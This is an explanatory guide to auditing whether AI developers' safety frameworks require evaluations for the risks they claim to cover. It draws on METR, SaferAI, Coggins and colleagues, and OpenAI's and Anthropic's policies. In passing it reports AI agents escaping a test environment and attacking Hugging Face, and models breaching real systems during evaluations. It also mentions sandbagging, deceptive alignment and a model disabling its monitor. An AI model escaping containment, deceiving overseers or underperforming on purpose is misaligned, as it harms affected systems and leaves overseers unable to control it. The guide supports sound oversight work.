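# Auditing whether an AI safety framework requires evaluation of the risks it claims to cover

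## What safety frameworks are and what a coverage audit compares

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will identify, evaluate and limit severe risks from its models. Developers write most of these frameworks, though public bodies have begun to write their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The risks are mostly catastrophes involving biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) count a risk as catastrophic if it can cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

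A coverage audit checks whether a developer commits to testing for each risk its safety framework names. The way these frameworks are produced does not guarantee that commitment.

### The parts of a framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, begins with risk categories, which are named classes of harm or dangerous capability. Its three categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts the framework at length. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

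The framework sets capability thresholds within each category. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without a human.

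Evaluations then show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it triggers safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. The last part of a framework is governance, the rules on who decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group approves the account of how each harm could come about.

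Not every framework has all of these parts. METR looked for nine common elements in the frameworks of twelve companies. It found deployment safeguards in all twelve, capability thresholds and a timetable for evaluations in nine each, and provisions for drawing out a model's full capabilities in seven.

A model evaluation tests how a model performs on a particular task. It can be a set of exam questions, a simulated break-in to a computer network, or an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. According to METR, Anthropic's biological evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined uplift trials for novices, tasks in automating pathogen acquisition, and a public benchmark of biology questions. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes the evaluations and safeguards.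 Unlike the framework, which sets out the developer's promises about models in general, the system card describes what happened with one model.

### How the Seoul commitments spread them

On 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of safety commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, unless it already had one.

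AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is eight paragraphs long. In it, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life cycle, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep it below the thresholds, and to be open about how they carry out these commitments.

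The text calls for frameworks "focused on severe risks" but doesn't list those risks, so each company decides which they are. Companies are also to consider evaluation results "as appropriate", but the text doesn't require an evaluation for every risk in a framework. A signatory could therefore write its own list of risks and decide for each one whether to test for it.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

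### Three comparisons

People who ask whether a framework "covers" a risk may have any of three comparisons in mind. Each needs different evidence and supports a different finding, so it helps to name them.

The *scope* comparison sets the risks in the world against the risks that the developer names. It needs an outside list to represent the risks in the world, and it identifies those that the framework leaves out. The best-known finding of this kind comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence on advanced AI guided by more than 100 experts. According to the report, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Frameworks place less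 emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, which the report treats as prominent risks.

The core of the audit is the *coverage* comparison, which checks the risks the developer names in the framework against the evaluations the framework requires. A finding is a claimed but unassessed risk, meaning one that the framework includes in its scope but does not require anyone to evaluate.

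The *compliance* comparison compares the evaluations that the framework requires with those that the developer carried out. The evidence comes from system cards and, where accessible, the developer's own records. This comparison can show that the developer broke a commitment. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks of this sort "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

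An invented framework shows how far the three can come apart. Suppose that a developer called Halden publishes this:

> We address severe risks from biological weapons, cyber offence, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Before every release, we will test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons and whether it can break into defended networks. We may assess how persuasive the model is where appropriate. We fund research into loss of control.

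Some months later, Halden releases a model. Its system card describes a test on biological weapons and an experiment on whether the model tries to disable the software that monitors it, but does not mention cyber offence. An auditor compares all this with an outside list of six risks, which contains Halden's four and the two that Bengio and colleagues found neglected.

| Risk | Named by Halden | Evaluation required | Evaluation reported |
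|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No ("may") | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No (research only) | Yes |
| Unlawful surveillance | No | No | No |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | No | No | No |

Halden's stated scope includes four of the six risks and omits surveillance and intimate imagery. It is debatable whether these omissions are a fault, because Halden can reply that both are serious harms that belong in some other policy.

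Halden lists four risks but requires an evaluation for only two of them. For manipulation, the word "may" permits a test of persuasion without requiring one. For loss of control, Halden pays for research, which is not an evaluation of a model. Halden therefore claims to cover both risks without committing to assess either, and it cannot dismiss them as irrelevant because it chose to list them.

On compliance, the system card reports one of the two required evaluations. Halden either skipped the cyber test or ran it and left it out of the card, and readers can't tell which from the card alone.

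The loss-of-control row is the most likely to mislead. A reader of the system card would correctly conclude that Halden tested this model for loss of control. But the framework doesn't require that experiment, so Halden could release its next model without it and not break any commitment. The framework fully covers cyber offence, but Halden may not have tested for it.

The coverage comparison has a practical advantage over the other two. Both of its lists come from one public document, so an auditor needs neither a theory of which AI risks matter most nor access to the company. Anyone who doubts the result can open the same document and look for the missing sentence. (People can still disagree about what a sentence requires, and "where appropriate" is exactly the kind of phrase they disagree about.)

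It also has a weakness: a developer can pass by claiming less. If Halden removed manipulation and loss of control from its opening sentence, its coverage would rise from two of four risks to two of two, but it would have run no extra tests and the public would know less about its concerns. An audit should therefore report the scope result alongside the coverage result.

An auditor should count a risk as unassessed even if no credible test for it exists, because someone deciding how far to trust the framework needs to know that it names the risk without testing for it. A developer might also object that naming such a risk is more honest than omitting it. This objection has some merit. Alaga and colleagues describe attempts to tie model evaluations to what people could do with a system in the real world as "still nascent", and forcing companies to run worthless tests would be no improvement.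 But the developer can write that it has no adequate test yet, and the auditor should record that admission.

### Who relies on the list of risks

The list of named risks is the part of a framework that others repeat most. METR and Bengio and colleagues both print tables of each company's "covered" threat models or risks, and a hurried reader could easily take "covered" to mean "tested". NVIDIA's entry in METR's table has four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. Yet METR's count of common elements places NVIDIA among the companies whose frameworks lack capability thresholds and a timetable for evaluations. NVIDIA may still require evaluation of all four risks, but the table doesn't show whether it does, so an auditor has to read the framework itself.

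Regulators have also begun to rely on these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly uses frameworks to hold companies accountable. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. Whether a company has followed its framework depends on what the framework requires, so a company that runs no evaluation has not departed from a framework that requires none.

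Courts may also consider these documents under the law on misleading the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. A company spokesperson replied, in KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

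These are allegations about conduct, so they belong with the compliance comparison. But the state argues that a public assurance about testing can deceive. If a court agrees, lawyers will have reason to ask what a company tells the public when it lists a risk as one it addresses.

### Rubrics that grade the whole document

Several groups have judged safety frameworks, mostly by grading each one as a whole. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked company statements against 42 recommended practices ahead of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. Titus proposed nine criteria in 2024, including clarity and robustness. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rate companies' safety practices more broadly. The Index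 uses 33 indicators in six domains.

The rubric of Alaga and colleagues, a good example of the approach, has seven criteria in three groups. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can verify either. Twenty-one indicators describe the criteria in more detail, and graders mark the framework on each criterion from A (the gold standard) to F. They can use a survey of experts, a Delphi study (a survey, a discussion and then a chance to revise the marks), or an audit with access to confidential material. Alaga and colleagues give sample grades only for imaginary frameworks, and they acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may score inconsistently.

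None of the 21 indicators measures, risk by risk, whether the text requires an evaluation. The closest is "causal pathways", which covers whether threat models, thresholds and evaluations together plausibly explain how the framework keeps risk down. A grader who applied it to Halden might notice that loss of control has no test, weigh that against the firm commitment on biological weapons, and give it a C. The grade alone would not show that a test was missing. A coverage audit gives a separate answer for each named risk, with the sentence that supports it or a note that no such sentence exists. It leaves out most of what the rubric grades, so Halden could require a test for all four of its risks and still deserve an F for external scrutiny.

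## Listing the risks a framework says it covers

A coverage audit begins with a list of the risks that a developer claims to address. A developer's documents can differ on which risks these are, as OpenAI's do on manipulation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 post that introduced version 2, excluded persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. An auditor who reads only one of these documents will miss either the exclusion or the later claim.

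### Which documents count

OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's framework under California's SB 53 and as the public framework summary that the EU Code of Practice calls for. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Together the two documents describe the company's practices, but they may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer one includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, a threshold far below the 10,000 deaths that Alaga and colleagues had in mind.

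Anthropic also has two such documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and, since December 2025, a Frontier Compliance Framework. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company calls the RSP "only one part of our overall approach to safety". It addresses some other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and deals with legal definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the Frontier Compliance Framework a weaker alternative to the RSP that sets no binding requirements for the models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, the document that California can enforce may commit Anthropic to less than the RSP, which is the one most people read.

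In 2024 SaferAI graded companies on everything they had published, but for the later study Stelling and colleagues read only one framework per company, mostly for fairness. They argue that large companies publish far more than small ones and that system cards vary too much in depth to compare. They also wanted to credit only standing commitments. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming (probing a model for harms that nobody has specified in advance) in 2022. If such a practice isn't in a company's framework, a reader can't tell whether the company still follows it or dropped it after one experiment.

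A broader choice guards against false omissions. Companies divide their promises among documents for ordinary reasons, such as a new law, and an auditor who reads only one will miss some of what they claim. Scope can also change how companies compare. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gives them 5% and 20%. (Some of that difference comes from what the two projects value and not just from what they read.)

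A reasonable compromise is to include every document that the developer presents as a standing framework for its models in general, and to audit these documents first separately and then together. Both of OpenAI's frameworks and both of Anthropic's qualify, but OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), does not. The post describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of use. These are substantial measures, but OpenAI could change them without revising either framework.

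Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is harder to classify. The RSP commits the company to producing such a report every three to six months, and each must set out the threat models, meaning the specific ways a model might cause harm. Because a report describes the models existing on a given date, it is mainly evidence about compliance. If a threat model appears only in the report, the auditor can note it separately.

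An auditor has to look for claimed risks and required evaluations in the same documents. Collecting claims from every document but required evaluations from only one will create false gaps, and doing the reverse will hide real ones.

### Fixing the version

Frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its public version history (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the changes were small, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

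The list of risks changed too. METR recorded three threat models for version 2.2: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), autonomous AI research, and cyber operations. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no row for cyber operations, radiological weapons or nuclear weapons, but it has one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which could sabotage the work people rely on them to do.

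OpenAI's older framework may soon change as well. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it after a model called Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Much of the text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement seems to have appeared by late November, so the text to audit is still version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

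Press accounts are no substitute for that text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed harmful persuasion among the high-risk areas in OpenAI's framework sixteen months after the company had put it outside the framework. Drafts can also mislead. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the company removed from the final version of August 2025. The auditor should save a copy of each document and note its version number, effective date and download date.

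### Recording each claim

The auditor then reads each document from start to finish and copies every passage that places a risk inside or outside its scope. The introduction and the table of thresholds are the obvious places, but claims also turn up in definitions, footnotes and lists of future research. Each entry needs the exact words, their location and one of four labels:

- A *full category* is a risk that the developer treats as a main heading.
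- A *lower tier* is a risk that the developer is studying but does not yet treat in full.
- An *example* illustrates a category without being one.
- An *explicit exclusion* is a statement that the framework leaves a risk out.

A few entries for OpenAI and Anthropic would look like this:

| Document | Wording | Location | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "Biological and Chemical" | Introduction | Full category |
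| OpenAI, announcement of version 2 | "Nuclear and Radiological" | Research Categories | Lower tier |
| OpenAI, announcement of version 2 | "Persuasion risks will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework" | After Research Categories | Explicit exclusion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Harmful manipulation" | Section 2.1, page 4 | Full category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "election interference" | Section 2.1, page 4 | Example |
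| Anthropic, RSP, version 3.4 | "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself" | Section 1, page 8 | Example |

A finished record would cite the framework itself in place of the announcement.

OpenAI's main headings are its Tracked Categories. Its lower tier, Research Categories, covers areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The five Research Categories in April 2025 were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and evaluations for them.

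Summaries tend to omit these distinctions. Stelling and colleagues say OpenAI divided autonomy into "tracked subcategories" and name four of the five areas, but OpenAI had kept all five out of its tracked tier. Magic, a developer of coding models, named cyber offence, AI research, autonomous replication "and potentially Biological Weapons Assistance" as its threat models. METR quotes that sentence but omits "potentially" from its table of covered threat models.

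Some claims take more interpretation. Anthropic's thresholds appear in a section of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic still claims to cover those risks, because it promises in a later section of its policy that its Risk Reports will address at least those threat models. The auditor should copy both passages. A general definition, however, shouldn't go on the list as a risk. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, which is too broad to check, while the four categories beneath it are specific enough.

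### One heading, several risks

The length of the list depends on how finely the auditor divides it. CBRN is a single heading for four risks, which a developer may treat very differently. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological evaluations. For nuclear weapons, it points to classified expertise and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and argues that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It promises more research on nuclear and radiological threats, but the tiers it uses to rank models mention neither.

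The term "loss of control" is even less precise. OpenAI uses it to mean being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement as possible causes. But its Preparedness Framework treats self-improvement as a separate category and puts autonomous replication in the lower tier. Other companies group these risks differently. In METR's table, Google DeepMind has separate entries for machine-learning research and misalignment, Microsoft includes AI research under advanced autonomy, and xAI has a single entry for loss of control.

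These divisions affect the audit's result. Suppose an auditor decides that OpenAI's newer framework requires evaluations for cyber offence, chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control, but not for nuclear, radiological or manipulation risks. If CBRN counts as one risk and passes because part of it has a test, coverage is three out of four, or 75%. If CBRN counts as four risks, coverage is four out of seven, or 57%.

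A workable rule is to keep the developer's headings and split one only where it treats the parts differently, for instance by giving them separate thresholds. OpenAI's CBRN heading would become at least two entries, one for chemical and biological threats and one for nuclear and radiological threats. Loss of control would split too, because OpenAI calls its tiers for that risk exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Each entry should include its original heading so that readers can count by entry or by heading. The rule penalises candour, because a developer that explains a risk in detail gives the auditor more places to find a gap than one that writes only "loss of control".

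### Two surveys of twelve frameworks

METR and SaferAI have examined frameworks from the same twelve companies. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. Only some companies included autonomous replication, advanced persuasion or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing its own. METR's table lists persuasion or manipulation only for Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.

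METR also counted how many of the twelve companies' frameworks contain common elements other than thresholds and evaluations. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve have provisions for accountability and for updating the policy.

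Stelling and colleagues scored how thoroughly each framework addresses a subject. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it addresses it partially with sparse details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower score than "we will".

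Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed every score. The team published its quotations and reasoning along with the scores. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk identification is the dimension closest to this step of the audit. Its median was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion in that dimension would have reached only 47%.

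Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four risk domains, usually from among cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude risks. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria a risk must meet to be included, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but according to Stelling and colleagues, neither company explains why the risks it excludes fail to meet those criteria.

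Cohere scores low overall but states its exclusions openly. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it considers the studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A reader can dispute that reason, and it looks weaker for autonomy after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, but Cohere has at least given one. When a company is silent, an auditor can't tell whether it considered a risk and rejected it or never thought of it. Cohere still scored no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions, so the quotations are worth reading as well as the scores.

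No company scored above 10% for its efforts to find unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest red-teaming may reveal some, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". An auditor should record a phrase like this but not count it as a risk category, because it doesn't specify what a test should measure.

Scenarios are far more useful for this purpose. Meta and xAI scored highest, with 41% and 31%, on risk modelling, which means working out how a risk could lead to harm. One of Meta's scenarios is the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. An auditor who lists this scenario knows what to look for in an evaluation.

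### Risks named in recent versions

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also appeared after SaferAI's study. The table below lists the main risks in more recent texts. METR recorded the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in December 2025, so an auditor would need to check for later versions.

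| Document | Date | Main risks named | Lower tier, exclusion or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Effective 8 July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Evaluations of automated research focus on AI research for now |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five Research Categories; excludes persuasion |
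| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Approach to manipulation, and most of loss of control, "exploratory" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | As of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Not in METR's table |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Not in METR's table |
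| xAI, Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Not in METR's table |

Of the five developers, only Anthropic has no cyber category in its row. This is surprising because Free Press Journal reported in August that the company had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. Anthropic may cover cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so an auditor would have to read that document before recording the risk as unclaimed.

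In its newer framework, OpenAI clearly claims to address harmful manipulation, so the risk belongs on the list of claims. It belongs there even though OpenAI adds in the same document that these risks "may be best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand.

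## Reading which evaluations the text requires, and how firmly

For each claimed risk, the auditor next looks for a sentence that commits the developer to test for it. Developers rarely put the whole commitment in one place. For example, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that before deployment "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations". This is the closest the document comes to a general duty to test. But the sentence doesn't specify any risk or who is responsible for the testing, and the auditor has to look elsewhere to learn which models are covered.

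### Taking a requirement apart

Five questions break such a passage down: who must act, what must they do, for which risk, when, and who may waive it?

The "what" in OpenAI's sentence is a set of automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The risks are listed on another page, where OpenAI says it measures its Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) during each covered deployment. A deployment is covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's written account of its protections) addresses the resulting risk. Covered deployments include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and some agents it uses only internally.

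OpenAI doesn't say who runs the tests. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, which also decides whether a doubtful case is covered. OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision on deployment.

The same questions give quite different answers for two other passages in the framework:

| Question | Automated tests | Independent testing | Nuclear and radiological risks |
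|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Not stated | OpenAI, with outside evaluators | OpenAI, with outside experts |
| What must they do? | Run the tests and report to the advisory group | Have outsiders evaluate the model | Develop threat models and ways of measuring the capability |
| For which risk? | The three Tracked Categories | The three Tracked Categories | Nuclear and radiological |
| When? | Before each covered deployment | If OpenAI deems deeper testing warranted, "when available and feasible" | No date |
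| Who may waive it? | The advisory group settles doubtful coverage; Leadership takes the final decision | OpenAI, by deciding that the model doesn't warrant it | OpenAI, by setting its own pace |

The passage on independent testing contains the word "will", but OpenAI can decline if the model doesn't warrant the testing, no evaluator is available, or the work isn't feasible. The nuclear passage also contains a firm "will", but it applies to research, so OpenAI could keep that promise without testing any model for nuclear risk.

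Asking which risks are evaluated can show that one risk in a category has no test of its own. In a footnote, OpenAI says it will use its biological evaluations as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It therefore doesn't require a separate test for chemical weapons, and an auditor should record that OpenAI tests chemical risk only by proxy.

In a passage about nuclear risks, OpenAI also says that it evaluates how well its models refuse dangerous questions about building weapons. This shows whether a model declines to help, but a model that declines might still be able to help if someone got past the refusal. The auditor should therefore record this as a test of a safeguard, not as an evaluation of nuclear capability.

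### How firm the words are

Engineers' usual reference for the meanings of "must", "should" and "may" is RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote in 1997 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards. In that document, "must", "shall" and "required" all mark an absolute requirement. "Should" means there may be valid reasons to do otherwise, but anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the consequences. "May" means the action is optional.

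OpenAI doesn't adopt this standard, so an auditor who uses it can't prove that the company meant the words in the same way. But the standard fits the framework reasonably well. According to OpenAI, models that reach the High threshold "must have safeguards" before deployment, a Safeguards Report "should include" an assessment of the remaining risk, and the advisory group "may opt" to consult an independent expert.

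"May" is ambiguous. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI writes that its determinations about a model's safety "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This could mean that staff are allowed to consult the group or that they might do so, and neither is a promise. The framework is firmer because it makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment in scope.

The standard doesn't include the phrase "as appropriate". A developer that must test "as appropriate" only has to decide whether a test is appropriate, and it usually makes that decision itself. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, for example, says that OpenAI estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The phrase would weaken the commitment less if the company named the person who decides, gave criteria and promised to record the reasons.

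Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, often without making clear who has the final say. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But with such wording, outsiders can't predict what a company will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

RFC 2119 also doesn't cover the plain present tense, which OpenAI uses for its central sentence on testing. The statement that "every covered model undergoes" tests could be a rule or a description of current practice. A sensible convention is to treat the present tense as a commitment if the passage says when the action happens and to which models, and as a description otherwise. By that convention, OpenAI's sentence is a commitment.

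A stated expectation is not a commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It had not published an update by then, but this broke no commitment because it had only said what it expected.

These distinctions give four levels of commitment strength:

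| Level | Typical wording | Example from OpenAI's framework | Is the evaluation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | "Must", "will", or the present tense with a stated occasion | Automated tests before each covered deployment | Yes |
| Qualified | A firm verb with "if we deem", "as appropriate" or "where feasible" | Evaluation by third parties | Only if the condition holds; report separately |
| Advisory | "Should", "strive", "expect" | Expected update before the Critical level | No |
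| Permissive | "May", "can", "could" | Independent expert opinion for the advisory group | No |

### The Mechanisms and Conditions model

The Mechanisms and Conditions model deals more directly with whether anyone in the company has the power to ignore the words, which a scale of wording can't show. The model comes from affordance theory, the study of how objects make actions easier or harder for their users. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, developed it with J. B. Chouinard in 2016 and expanded it in a 2020 book. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which Davis co-authored, applies the model to OpenAI's framework.

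The model has six mechanisms, which are easiest to see in a car:

- *Request*: a chime prompts the driver to fasten the seat belt, but the driver can ignore it.
- *Demand*: the car won't start until the driver fastens the belt.
- *Encourage*: cruise control makes it easy to hold a steady speed.
- *Discourage*: a stiff pedal makes it tiring to drive fast.
- *Refuse*: a speed limiter makes it impossible to go above a set speed.
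- *Allow*: the radio can play any station, and nothing about it favours one over another.

Requests and demands originate with the object, while encouragement, discouragement and refusal are responses to something a person already wants to do. A person can work around any of these except a demand or a refusal.

Three conditions determine for whom, and under what circumstances, a mechanism works. *Perception* is whether people know that the action is open to them or expected of them, *dexterity* is whether they can carry it out, and *cultural and institutional legitimacy* is whether those around them accept that they may do it. A chime doesn't work as a request to a driver who can't hear it. Similarly, a rule about testing may achieve little in a company if the staff responsible for it don't have the time or computing power to run the tests.

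Three passages from OpenAI's framework show how the coding works. The advisory group "may opt" for an independent opinion, which is an *allow* for the group. The group "will strive" to make recommendations that disrupt as little as possible, which is a *request*, because members can still conclude that only a disruptive measure will work. OpenAI also says that Leadership can decide without the group, which does not have the ability to "filibuster". This is a *refuse* for the group, because it can't block a decision by withholding its advice, but an *allow* for Leadership, so an auditor who doesn't record the actor will miss one of the two codes.

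### Coggins and colleagues on OpenAI's framework

Coggins and colleagues examined which risks OpenAI's April 2025 framework prioritises for evaluation and how it provides for mitigating them. They first listed the prioritised risks and matched them to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They then coded what the text does for three actors: OpenAI's Leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

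The match with the repository came out like this:

| Coding | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | None |
| Requests some evaluation | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; governance failure; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
| Requests some research | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; lack of capability or robustness |
| Allows evaluation | The other 18, including discrimination, privacy, fraud, overreliance, environmental harm and AI welfare |

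Two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories (cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons) fall under a single subdomain, cyberattacks and weapons. The third, self-improvement, accounts for the other two subdomains with a requested evaluation. Coverage within a subdomain is partial. For example, OpenAI requests research on nuclear and radiological weapons but, according to Coggins and colleagues, no research on or evaluation of lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

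Most of the remaining findings concern who holds power. Leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair, provides the resources for testing, may reject the group's recommendations, and can make decisions without the group. The board's committee oversees these decisions and the board may reverse them, which Coggins and colleagues code as a request for accountability. They doubt that this check is robust, partly because they believe the CEO, Sam Altman, helps to lead the committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation. But in September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted the committee with Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman, so this part of their argument was out of date when they made it.

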